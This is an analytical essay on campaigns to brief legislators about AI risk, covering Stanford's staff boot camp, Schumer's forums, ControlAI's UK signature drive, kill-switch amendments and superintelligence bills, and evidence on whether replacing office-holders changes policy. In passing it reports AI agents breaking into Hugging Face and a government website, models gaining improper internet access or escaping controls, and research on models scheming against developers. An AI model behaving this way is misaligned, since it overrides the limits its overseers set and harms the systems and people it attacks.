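Most AI courses for Congress are for staff. The best known is a three-day boot camp at Stanford University, which met again on August 10–12, 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on AI* (2026). Staff from both chambers apply for places, and participants hear from Stanford academics, technology executives and civil society groups. The 2023 programme covered international security, jobs, bias, privacy and healthcare, and ended with a certificate, according to VentureBeat's *The Stanford University boot camp teaching Congress about AI*. The 2024 camp had 13 Republican and 13 Democratic staffers, according to LegiStorm's *Stanford's AI boot camp continues to welcome congressional staffers*.

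As evidence of the camp's success, Stanford HAI has cited rising applications (up 40% in one year), participants' praise, and the careers of former participants, one of whom joined President Biden's cabinet. This evidence shows that staff value the camp, but not whether participants went on to draft better bills. Ambitious staffers who apply for a course in California may also have been heading for senior jobs anyway.

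The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, offered a longer course in 2026. Its *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* describes six weeks of private presentations and discussions for congressional policy staff, built around the institute's own research. It calls the programme nonpartisan and says it looks at AI through a "market-oriented lens", with themes that include the benefits of competition and the dangers of government picking winners. Because the institute states its slant openly, staff have a better chance of correcting for it than the judges did, who saw a balanced list of lecturers. To correct for it, staff would still need to know the arguments that the course leaves out.

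Other courses select their students by invitation. A file from the House Committee on Ethics (2026) contains a February letter to a policy assistant on the House science committee from the organisers of an AI seminar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for senior congressional staff. Organisers who choose their guests can reach the people who will write a particular bill, which first-come admission can't guarantee. They can also choose guests who are likely to agree with them. Manne admitted judges in order of application partly to avoid the charge that donors were picking the students.

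Other training, like the kind Wilson proposed to the House, teaches staff to use AI rather than to judge its risks. The House Subcommittee on Modernization and Innovation (2026) described a plan to give House staff licences for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and training in how to use it. At the time of its hearing, 150 members' offices had licences. *Can Congress Use AI?* (Tews, 2026) is also about helping offices use AI responsibly and with confidence.

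Pakistan's technology ministry and a national technology fund worked with Alibaba Cloud, which sells computing services, to start an AI leadership programme for senior officials. The programme teaches strategy, governance and applications, and is meant to speed up the adoption of AI across government, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Pakistan launches AI leadership programme for public sector*. If the earlier Pakistani trial is a guide, such a course may well raise spending on digital services, which would benefit a company that sells them, though the officials may still learn things that are true and useful.

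### Who signs up

Voluntary courses attract people who are already interested, so comparing participants with everyone else will exaggerate what a course achieves. The judges study avoids part of this problem by comparing participants with one another, but it can't show how judges who never applied would have responded. In Pakistan attendance was compulsory, and the econometrics training worked about as well for officials who had asked for the self-help book as for those who had wanted econometrics. Officials with low mathematics scores also benefited about as much as the others. This suggests that officials can learn even if they lack interest or aptitude, though many of them won't attend if they have a choice.

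A course with more applicants than places could measure its effect by admitting people at random and following everyone who applied. Suppose Stanford admitted 30 staffers by lottery and turned away another 30, then compared the share of each group that worked on an AI bill in the following year. The margin of error on the difference would be about 25 percentage points, or about 11 after five years of lotteries. One year would be enough to detect an effect as large as the Pakistani one, but even five would be too few to detect one as small as the effect of Zelizer's briefings on cosponsorship. Organisers could learn more by pooling results from several courses, or by asking all applicants months later to find the flaws in the same draft bill.

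### Acting out a crisis

In a tabletop exercise, officials sit around a table and act out an emergency. An organiser gives each player a role, such as a cabinet secretary or the head of an AI company, and describes an event. The players decide what to do, and the organiser announces the consequences. After several rounds the group discusses what went wrong.

Exercises suit decisions that officials rarely make and might have to make within hours. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, for example, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model after a verifier reported an imminent risk. Players rehearsing this decision would have to work out who calls the company, what happens to hospitals that use the model, and who tells the public. If two departments each wait for the other to act, the players have found a coordination problem that matters however likely a catastrophe is.

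The designer of an exercise makes up the consequences of the players' decisions. When the players suspend the model, the designer can announce that the danger has passed, that a copy has already escaped, or that a Chinese company has taken the lead. Players may come away believing that suspensions work, that they come too late, or that they do more harm than good. In each case they have learned what the designer thinks. The objection that exercises teach their designers' assumptions is correct about the consequences, and players may find those assumptions harder to notice in a vivid exercise than in a written report.

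One way to guard against a biased script is to have supporters and opponents of strict rules each write the consequences for the same crisis, then assign officials to the two versions at random. If the two groups leave with different opinions of the FRONTIER Act, the difference came from the script. If both groups find the same gap in the chain of command, that finding deserves more trust.

Organisers can also measure performance instead of asking players whether they found the exercise useful. Pakistan's academy does this in its general training. In one scenario, the prime minister wants more resources for personal security while a provincial leader wants help with floods, and a panel of former judges, academics and retired officials scores how the trainees organise their team. Mehmood and colleagues found that econometrics training made no difference to these scores. Weighing evidence and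 working together under pressure seem to be separate skills, so a government preparing for an AI emergency would need to practise teamwork even if its officials were excellent at weighing evidence. To test whether an exercise had a lasting effect, the government could run an unannounced drill six months later and time how long officials take to reach the right person.

### Watching a model at work

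In a demonstration, officials can see for themselves what AI can do, for example by giving a model a task and watching it find a security flaw. In lectures and exercises, they have to rely on someone else's account. Boot camp participants got some interactive experience of this kind when they visited Stanford's laboratories.

The main weakness of demonstrations is that the presenter chooses what to show. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 5% of attempts. A presenter who tries it 20 times has a 64% chance of recording at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰), and can then play the recording to legislators without faking anything. Whether the recording misleads them depends on what they are trying to judge. One success may be all that matters for judging a cyber threat, because an attacker can also try 20 times. But a legislator deciding whether hospitals can rely on the same model needs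 to know how often it failed.

An unimpressive demonstration can also mislead. Staff who watch Copilot misread a bill may conclude that fears about AI are overblown, but an office assistant shows little about what the strongest models can do with more time and better tools. Presenters can reduce both errors by letting officials choose the task on the spot and by reporting the success rate over many attempts for more than one model. Researchers could then ask officials to predict how often a model will succeed at a new task and compare their predictions with the results. This would be a better test of what officials learned than a questionnaire about how impressed they were.

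## Attempts to inform lawmakers and leaders about AI risk

Most AI courses in Washington are for staff, but in September 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader of the US Senate, set out to teach senators. He organised nine private meetings, called AI Insight Forums, with another Democrat and two Republicans. More than 150 guests spoke at the meetings over three months, and more than 60 of the 100 senators attended the first.

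The guests that day included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and Bill Gates, along with union and civil rights leaders. Schumer asked them whether government should have a role in regulating AI, and said afterwards that they all raised their hands. Senators learned little from this about what the rules should be. Guests at a December forum on catastrophic risk disagreed sharply. They included Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence to cause human extinction unless governments stop its development, and Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who considers such fears far-fetched.

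The four organisers published a roadmap in May 2024 that called for $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-defence AI research. On catastrophic risk, it mostly asked Senate committees to investigate further. Congress passed no broad AI law afterwards. It did pass the Take It Down Act in 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The roadmap had suggested legislation of this kind, but two senators from outside the group wrote the bill, and teenage victims campaigned for it.

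By then Republicans had won control of the Senate, so Schumer no longer set its agenda. Without a test of what senators knew before and after the forums, we can't tell whether they learned too little or learned enough but lacked the votes.

### From a cold email to a signature

ControlAI, which campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligence, briefs politicians one at a time and ends each briefing with a specific request. When it began approaching British politicians in late 2024, it had no contacts in Parliament. Its staff emailed politicians who had never heard of them, and kept emailing those who didn't reply.

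In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez describes the 45-minute briefings she leads. She begins with a 2023 statement in which AI scientists and company heads called extinction from AI a risk that deserves global priority. The politician then reads the list of people who signed it. The list shows that famous scientists and the heads of AI companies are worried, so she doesn't have to prove on the spot that AI could kill everyone.

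The briefer then explains that engineers train AI systems instead of writing them line by line, and don't fully understand the result. The briefing also covers research on models that scheme against their developers, polls on regulation and recent press articles. The briefer compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, which companies must show to be safe before the public uses them.

Much of this was new to the audience. García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the politicians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. One assumed that a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk.

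At the end of a briefing, the briefer asks the politician to sign a public statement and to suggest colleagues who might be interested. ControlAI later put more emphasis on what politicians could do next, because one had interrupted a briefing to complain: "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that supporters have since written articles, asked ministers questions and called for a ban on superintelligence in debates. Of the 140 introductory briefings in that account, 126 were with politicians and 14 with staff alone.

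By May 5, 2026, 16 months into the campaign, 125 politicians had signed, according to the assessment by lgonza and a co-author. Of these, 93 were members of the UK Parliament, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 were members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three ControlAI employees did the parliamentary work. About 48.5% of the politicians who had not signed before their meeting signed after it.

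### What a signature shows

The assessment calls 48.5% a conversion rate in the sales sense. The figure doesn't measure how many politicians changed their position, since some may have shared ControlAI's concerns before the meeting and signed because someone asked them to.

The statement says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI. It praises specialised AI for its use in science and medicine, but warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It says Britain can get the benefits and limit the risks by "delivering on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

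The assessment's rating of this as a demanding request is only partly convincing. Labour had promised binding regulation in its 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP could sign without departing from party policy. The statement's first sentence is true whatever the signatory believes about extinction, and the statement doesn't mention a ban. However, several aides and MPs told García Martínez beforehand that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", so signing must have looked risky to some.

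Later actions are better evidence of commitment. In March 2026, 11 MPs signed an amendment that ControlAI had helped write. About 46 MPs had signed the statement by May, so at most a quarter of them went on to back the amendment. Some may not have known about it or may have disliked its details. Still, a reasonable starting estimate of likely votes for strict AI laws is well below 125.

### Who would have signed anyway

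ControlAI's 48.5% can't be compared with the 5.4 percentage points that Zelizer's briefings added to cosponsorship, because Zelizer subtracted the share of legislators who signed without a briefing and ControlAI had no comparison group. ControlAI's figure includes people who would have signed after a short email and leaves out everyone who ignored the invitation. About 7% of all MPs had signed by May.

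Many politicians seem to have signed without being briefed first. ControlAI held a little over 160 meetings. Even if each had been with a different politician who hadn't yet signed, a rate of 48.5% would produce only about 80 signatures. The other 45 or so must have come from people who signed without a meeting or before it began. The assessment attributes only five to ten signatures to emails from constituents. The other signatories may have followed colleagues, in which case the briefings achieved more than the rate suggests. Or they may have agreed all along, in which case ControlAI was partly finding existing supporters rather than persuading new ones.

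García Martínez believes that support spread from colleague to colleague once 40 or 50 politicians had signed. The timing of signatures partly supports this. By mid-May 2025 ControlAI had briefed just over 70 politicians and persuaded about a third of them to sign, which is roughly 25 signatures, or four or five a month. The total passed 100 around December, a pace of about 11 a month, and reached 125 the following May, a pace of about five a month. Growth therefore sped up in 2025, as expected if politicians were taking cues from colleagues, but then slowed, even though García Martínez wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster". Staff may have turned their attention to legislation, or the most easily persuaded politicians may already have signed.

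ControlAI could have learned much more with little extra work by choosing at random whom to approach first, since three people couldn't brief everyone at once. Suppose it had spent the first year emailing a random half of the 650 MPs, and 7% of those had signed compared with 2% of the rest. The difference of five percentage points would have a margin of error of about three. Even if some MPs influenced colleagues in the other half, that would be better evidence than a conversion rate. ControlAI could still try this in countries where it has approached few legislators.

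### Comparison with eight other campaigns

lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI's campaign with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient. The comparison had no control group. They disclose ties to ControlAI and relied on it for most of their information about its campaign.

Two of the eight campaigns did not recruit parliamentarians. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 local councillors in two months, and Greenpeace collected pledges from voters. After 40 years, the anti-poverty charity Results UK counts more than 375 parliamentarians in the cross-party groups it works with. The other five campaigns mainly recruited MPs, so the fairest comparison leaves out the House of Lords members and devolved politicians ControlAI recruited.

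| Campaign and aim | MPs recruited | Period | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (a climate law) | 412 | 3.5 years | 9.8 |
| People's Pledge (a referendum on the EU) | 87 | 1 year | 7.3 |
| ControlAI (regulation of powerful AI) | about 46 | 16 months | 2.9 |
| Zero Hour (a climate and nature law) | 192 | 5.5 years | 2.9 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group (against net zero policies) | about 50 | 3 years | 1.4 |
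| Conservative Environment Network (green policies) | over 130 at its peak | 15 years | 0.7 |

By this count, ControlAI was about as fast as Zero Hour and much slower than the two leading campaigns. It looks faster in the assessment because the assessment counts all 125 politicians.

The assessment's best argument is that the other campaigns had an easier start. Zero Hour began after Parliament had passed a climate law and declared a climate emergency. Boris Johnson signed the People's Pledge within ten days of its launch, and polls showed 61% of the public in favour of a referendum. ControlAI started with an unfamiliar subject and no famous supporter in Parliament, so matching Zero Hour's pace with three people is a good result. But the assessment relies on its authors' own judgment of how new each subject was, and they chose the comparison campaigns knowing ControlAI's results.

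Recruiting lawmakers also matters less than what happens afterward. Friends of the Earth asked MPs only to add their names to a parliamentary motion, which commits them to little. However, about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs during that campaign, which may have made the signatures count for more. The Climate Change Act became law in 2008.

### From signatures to legislation

ControlAI's supporters credit it with prompting two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened the first on January 8. According to the House of Lords Library, the question for debate cited a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about AI systems that might evade human control. Fairfax asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban (Parallel Parliament,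 2026).

Fairfax also recalled speaking in the Lords about the dangers of AI while in his 20s, and traced his lifelong interest to a book called *The Silicon Idol*. ControlAI may have helped him find allies and an occasion to raise the issue, but he was sympathetic long before the campaign existed.

The second debate, on January 29, was about an international moratorium, and Lord Hunt thanked ControlAI for its support. According to Parallel Parliament, one speaker praised Baroness Harding's comparison with the Warnock committee, whose work on in vitro fertilisation set limits on embryo research before scientists could reach them. This suggests that some peers had thought about the subject for themselves rather than just repeating a briefing.

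Other groups were also informing politicians. The MP who opened a Commons debate on AI in December 2025 thanked two people from the campaign group PauseAI for help preparing for it, according to Parallel Parliament (2025).

In March 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to add a "kill switch" to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would have let ministers take powers to shut down data centres or AI systems if AI had compromised important networks and posed a catastrophic risk. Data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment and rehearse a shutdown, and the minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of ordering one. Companies could have asked the High Court to cancel an order or award compensation. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) gives the amendment's full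 text.

The amendment was listed for debate in the Commons on June 16, but MPs did not vote on it. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists the three amendments MPs voted on that day, all of which concerned other subjects and were defeated. The bill then passed the Commons without the kill switch. According to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, later proposed a similar power in the Lords with ControlAI's backing.

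**The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill** would go further and ban AI systems that could seriously damage national security by overriding or evading human authorities. It would also restrict the steps that lead to such systems, with fines or prison for offenders, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. ControlAI drafted the bill with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, as ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* explains, and Sobel introduced it on September 8, 2026.

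The bill has little chance of becoming law. Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, and such bills rarely pass without government support, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The government said that day that a ban was not the "right approach", but that it was exploring narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

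Six weeks later the government did propose something narrower. An October 19 amendment to the cyber bill would help the government find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) writes that a new government clause from about the same time would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

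### Briefings or incidents

It is tempting to see the October amendment as the result of nearly two years of briefings. But in July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and people who proposed new rules that autumn kept referring to it. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* links the attack to amendments by Lord Tarassenko that would give the AI Security Institute legal powers. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads the campaign with ControlAI, also cited the attack as a reason for urgent action when interviewed by Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*

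The incidents can't explain the first 125 signatures, which came before them, and they didn't visibly add many more. Ahmed still gave the number as "more than 125" at the end of July, and Sobel wrote "over 125" when making the case for the bill, though ControlAI may have stopped collecting signatures or updating the figure. García Martínez names two earlier outside influences, the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the speed of AI progress. Those could have helped with the signatures, but we can't tell how much without a comparison group.

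The government's change is harder to credit to the briefings. In July 2026 a minister was still telling the Lords about a forthcoming "regulation for growth Bill", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The proposal for inspection powers came after both the attack and a change of prime minister. The briefings may still have affected what happened next, because MPs who already understood the problem had a draft amendment ready when ministers started looking for ideas. Comparing the government's clause with the earlier drafts line by line could help test this, since borrowed wording would be good evidence of influence.

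ControlAI's focus on backbenchers, members who hold no government post, also limits what its briefings can do directly. The assessment found about one recorded ministerial meeting for ControlAI, compared with at least 530 for the AI industry and its allies. Ministers in Britain must publicly support agreed government policy, so they could hardly sign a campaign statement that went beyond it. Backbenchers can ask questions, propose amendments and persuade colleagues, but the government controls most of Parliament's time. ControlAI reported that it had briefed the prime minister's office by February 2026, but Burnham became prime minister that July, so the officials who heard the briefing may have left.

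### The dispute over opening with extinction

More than 100 politicians have signed a text that contains the word "extinction", although aides had told García Martínez that nobody would. This doesn't show that extinction is the best topic to open a briefing with. A briefing that began with cyberattacks might have won 200 signatures, or fewer from people who cared more.

Extinction risk, however, appears to motivate the general public less than other harms from AI. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, a British research group, measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about different harms from AI. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, extinction scored lowest, at 14. Critics of ControlAI's approach conclude that campaigners should start with harms people can see near them, such as data centres that use local water or chatbots that harm children.

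The two results are compatible. The trial measured what moves people who read about a harm, while the politicians ControlAI briefed spent 45 minutes with someone who could answer their objections. Politicians may also feel responsible for threats that a private citizen feels powerless to affect. ControlAI's briefers also back up the word by first citing the scientists and company heads who have used it. Some politicians suspected those company heads of exaggerating to attract investment. García Martínez answers that the warnings also come from Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak freely, and from employees who risked losing valuable shares by speaking out.

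In experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi with about 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. The results suggest that talk of extinction does not distract people from present harms, contrary to a common objection.

It is harder to tell whether listeners end up with more accurate beliefs. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after a Harvard talk by Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares argued that superintelligence would kill everyone, and a moderator raised counterarguments. The 89 people who answered both surveys estimated the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Their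 median estimate rose from about 50% before the talk to about 70% after it.

| Earlier knowledge of the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert (by their own description) | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The study had no comparison group, its audience chose to attend, and Soares helped write it. Its finding that newcomers changed their views most is still relevant to politicians, most of whom know little about AI. Newcomers may have moved most because the arguments were good and experts already knew them, or because newcomers couldn't spot the weak points. If a briefing persuades mainly newcomers, we can't tell from the signatures which explanation is right.

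ControlAI could reduce this doubt by telling politicians how widely experts disagree. In a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares cite, the median AI researcher put the probability of such an outcome at 5%, and the mean was 16%. These figures would give officials a better basis for judging the risk than the names of worried scientists alone, and 5% is high enough to justify a good deal of regulation. ControlAI could also brief some politicians with an outside critic in the room. If those politicians signed at about the usual rate, that would be good evidence that ControlAI's success doesn't depend on politicians hearing only one side.

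### Canada and the United States

ControlAI has used the same method abroad with even fewer people. In Canada, one employee met 100 legislators in about nine months. ControlAI's head, Andrea Miotti, posting as Andrea (2026), reports that this work led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. The witnesses Miotti lists include Bourgon, two people from ControlAI, and Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. All five want to stop or restrict the development of superintelligence. Hearings can reach more legislators than private briefings, and members can question witnesses in public. Hearings inform members better if the committee also calls people who disagree.

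In the United States, ControlAI used the equivalent of about 1.2 full-time staff to brief 18 members of Congress in about nine months and meet aides from more than 90 offices. The American results depend much more on what aides pass on than the British results do, because most of the British briefings were with politicians themselves. Miotti writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that ControlAI has also shared a draft bill with offices in both parties.

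In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI's draft may have helped, but it would let other AI development continue, while the Sanders bill would pause all advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Sanders's office explained the bill by pointing to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that had escaped their controls, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Sanders was already a critic of large technology companies, so the bill probably doesn't show that he changed his mind. It was unlikely to pass because Republicans held both chambers.

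### The president's change of tone

President Trump seemed to shift his position on AI within two months. On September 14, 2026, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In early November, according to Reuters, he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China.

In between, Trump had several chances to hear the case for caution. He had dinner with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on September 27, and two days later hosted the leaders of most major technology companies at the White House. Huo reports in *Trump hosts tech executives as administration doubles down on AI* that, among the guests, OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a coordinated slowdown, while Nvidia and Meta opposed one and argued against excessive regulation.

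Trump showed no sign that week that the dinner had changed his mind. At the White House event he said, "We do not surrender to fears about what technologies will do to us," and called self-regulation the most appropriate approach. Huo doesn't report what Amodei said at the dinner, but it was probably close to what Amodei had told a security briefing a few days earlier, that AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole" if managed badly, as quoted in Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*.

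**Incidents** are another possible cause. In late September OpenAI cancelled the release of its most advanced model and paused training after its models gained improper access to the internet. The public also learned that an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian government website. But Trump knew or could have known all of this when he dismissed the fears on September 29, so any effect the incidents had must have been delayed.

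**Public opinion** fits the timing somewhat better. Americans voted in the midterm elections on November 3, and Huo describes a president trying to convince people that AI was good for them as they grew more worried about jobs, data centres and safety. A politician in that position could accept "guardrails" without changing his or her mind about the technology.

Advisers could have urged either more or less caution on AI. Miotti quotes Vice President J.D. Vance telling AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop." But Sacks opposed official approvals for AI models, and Clayton opposed a pause.

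The reports by Huo and Global News came out before the November remark and do not describe what anyone told Trump in private, so they don't show which of these mattered. The shift may also have been smaller than it sounded. Bloomberg reported that on November 19 Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". His position in both months reflected concern about falling behind China. Trump may have adopted a popular word but not the policies that safety advocates associate with it.

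Burnham's case is easier to study because the AI Security Institute published its letter to the prime minister. Anyone can compare the letter's warnings with the policies Burnham announced. To do the same for Trump, researchers would need dated records of briefings or accounts from several people who were present and had different views.

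## Whether policy changes when the office-holder changes

Andy Burnham became Britain's prime minister in July 2026 and took a harder line on AI in November. If the change of prime minister caused the harder line, it did more than nearly two years of briefings to backbenchers. But replacing office-holders works as a general strategy only if four conditions hold. The candidates for a post must differ in what they would decide, and the post must leave its holder free to act on that difference. The newcomer must also differ from whoever would otherwise have got the job, who may not resemble the person leaving it. Finally, the difference must last.

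Replacement fails if any of these premises is false. Appointing a minister who wants strict rules changes nothing if the cabinet overrules the minister, or if the rival for the job wanted the same rules. Researchers have tested the premises mostly on elections, economic growth and court cases, and the evidence is much better for some premises than for others.

### What close elections reveal

Democrats and Republicans in Congress vote very differently, but that doesn't prove that replacing one with the other would change much. Massachusetts elects more Democrats than Alabama partly because its voters are more liberal, and those voters might push a Republican to the left as well. In that case, voters would *affect* what politicians do. If politicians follow their own views despite this pressure, voters only *elect* policies by choosing who holds office.

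Lee, Moretti and Butler (2004), in *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?*, separated the two using elections to the House of Representatives from 1946 to 1995. They used 915 races in which the Democrat received between 48% and 52% of the vote. Small accidents of turnout can tip races this close, so the seats Democrats won should be nearly as similar to the seats Republicans won as if a coin toss had decided each race. They measured how each winner voted with a score from 0 (least liberal) to 100 (most liberal), which Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group, bases on about 20 important votes in each two-year Congress.

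A party that holds a seat has an advantage at the next election, so a Democrat defending a narrowly won seat is in a stronger position than a Democrat challenging for a seat that Republicans narrowly won. If fear of voters restrains politicians, the stronger Democrat can vote more liberally after the next election than the weaker one, who has to stay closer to the centre.

| What Lee and colleagues estimated | Result |
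|---|---|
| Gap in scores between narrowly Democratic and narrowly Republican seats, right after the close race | 47.6 points |
| Increase in the Democrats' chance of winning the next election if they won the close race | 48 percentage points |
| Gap after the next election that the change in who sits should produce (47.6 × 0.48) | 22.8 points |
| Actual gap after the next election | 21.2 points |
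| Left over for pressure from voters (21.2 − 22.8) | −1.6 points, or about zero |

The change in who held the seats accounts for the entire actual gap. If voter pressure had also mattered, the gap would have been larger than 22.8.

The method depends on close races being like coin tosses. Lee and colleagues found that districts on either side of the 50% line had similar incomes, levels of schooling and locations, and that their representatives had voted similarly before the close race. The result held in every decade and for a dozen other interest groups' ratings. Button (2018), in *A Replication of "Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?"*, found the same result with newer statistical methods and elections up to 2012. The estimate can't rule out an effect of a few points, but it does rule out anything close to the 47.6-point difference between the parties.

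This strongly supports the premise that office-holders differ. Two members from nearly identical districts vote almost 50 points apart, and neither seems to move towards the other when their seat is at risk. An advocate who wants a different voting record would do better to try to replace the member than to threaten the current one.

However, the study compares parties, so it doesn't show what happens when one Republican replaces another in a primary. Some Democrats in the data voted more conservatively than some Republicans. The study also tests only pressure from a general election, and a legislator who ignores a tight race may still respond to evidence about what a bill would do.

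Legislators can respond to voters on a single bill. Adam Zelizer told the Niskanen Center about two experiments by Daniel Bergan, in which interest groups asked voters to contact randomly chosen state legislators. One concerned a bill on smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire, and the other a bill on bullying in Michigan. The contact made legislators 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill, two or three times the effect that Zelizer's own briefings had on cosponsorship. A legislator can give way to voters on a few bills like these without much changing a score based on 20 votes on other subjects.

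### Members who change sides

Lee and colleagues also cite work by the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, who estimated the positions of members of Congress from all their recorded votes. They found that members tended to keep the same position throughout their careers, even when new district boundaries gave them different voters.

The political scientist David Karol reached a different conclusion about particular issues. His *Party Position Change in American Politics* (2009) traced how the parties changed sides on subjects such as trade, abortion and race, and found that much of the change came from sitting members changing their positions. They did so when the groups supporting their party changed, or when the party tried to attract new groups. George H. W. Bush supported abortion rights early in his career and opposed them after joining Ronald Reagan's presidential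 ticket in 1980. Richard Gephardt, a Democratic congressman, went from opposing abortion rights to supporting them before running for president in 1988.

The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because scores like Poole and Rosenthal's place members relative to one another. If every Democrat voted for free trade and every Republican against it, and then both parties switched sides, the votes would still divide the same people. The scores would barely change, even though every member had reversed position on trade.

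The close-election study also would not detect a conversion of this kind. Lee and colleagues looked for differences between stronger and weaker candidates, and such a conversion would affect Democrats in safe and marginal seats alike. Their result is good evidence that individual members don't moderate to keep their seats, but it is little evidence of whether whole parties can change their minds.

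AI risk is a newer issue than any of these, and most legislators have no long record on it to defend. Many could support an audit rule without reversing an earlier position. That makes Karol's pattern the better guide for now. Incumbents can still move in large numbers, and which way they move may depend on whether unions, churches, technology companies or national security officials make a legislator's position on AI a condition of their support. A good briefing could matter more at this stage than it would on abortion, where a member who switches has to explain years of earlier votes.

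If the parties settle on opposing positions, the evidence from close elections will matter more. Replacing a Republican with a Democrat, or the reverse, would then change a vote on AI more reliably than it does today, and persuading one member to break with the party would be harder. But Karol's cases suggest that a party's position could still shift again without most of its members losing their seats. An advocate who gives up on every current opponent could miss a change of mind in the groups those opponents depend on.

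### When national leaders die

A president or prime minister has far more power than a legislator, so replacement might matter most at the top. The effect is hard to measure because voters often remove leaders when the economy is already doing badly. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents after the Second World War. Such deaths should be unrelated to the state of the economy, and they confirmed that earlier economic growth didn't predict the deaths.

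For each leader, they compared average growth in the five years before the death with the five years after it, excluding the year of the death. They then asked whether the change was unusually large for that country, since growth fluctuates and would have changed somewhat even if leaders made no difference.

Changes in economic growth around leaders' deaths varied about 31% more than usual. Jones and Olken calculate that a leader one standard deviation better than average, roughly in the top sixth, adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% afterwards. In Mozambique, output shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who died in a plane crash in 1986, and then grew by 2.4% a year. Such cases prove little on their own, because many other deaths had no visible effect.

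After a leader's death, growth was as likely to fall as to rise, and the average change was −0.1 percentage points. The study therefore shows that it matters who leads a country, but gives no reason to expect the next leader to be better. Someone who wants to improve policy by replacing officials must be able to tell beforehand which candidate would decide well. In the study, neither the age of the leader who died nor their time in office predicted how growth would change.

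The effect also came from autocracies. Growth changed much more than usual after the deaths of 29 autocrats, but the deaths of 22 democratic leaders had no detectable effect. Among the autocrats, the effect was strong for the nine who ruled without political parties and absent for the 15 whose countries had them. These groups are small, but the pattern is what one would expect if other institutions limit what a leader can do.

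Leaders of democracies may still matter. With only 22 deaths, the study could have missed a moderate effect. A dead prime minister's successor usually comes from the same party, often from the same cabinet, so the two may have wanted much the same policies. An election that brings in the opposition could make a bigger difference. Economic growth is also a demanding test, because a leader can transform the rules for one industry without visibly changing national income.

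Studies of narrower policies can detect smaller effects. Jones and Olken found that inflation changed after autocrats died, but they found no convincing change in trade, government spending or armed conflict. They also cite research by Christina and David Romer, who found that different heads of the US Federal Reserve pursued different monetary policies. The US is a democracy, but the law gives the Federal Reserve unusual independence over monetary policy. How much freedom a post gives its holder may matter more than whether the country is a democracy.

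### What one person is free to decide

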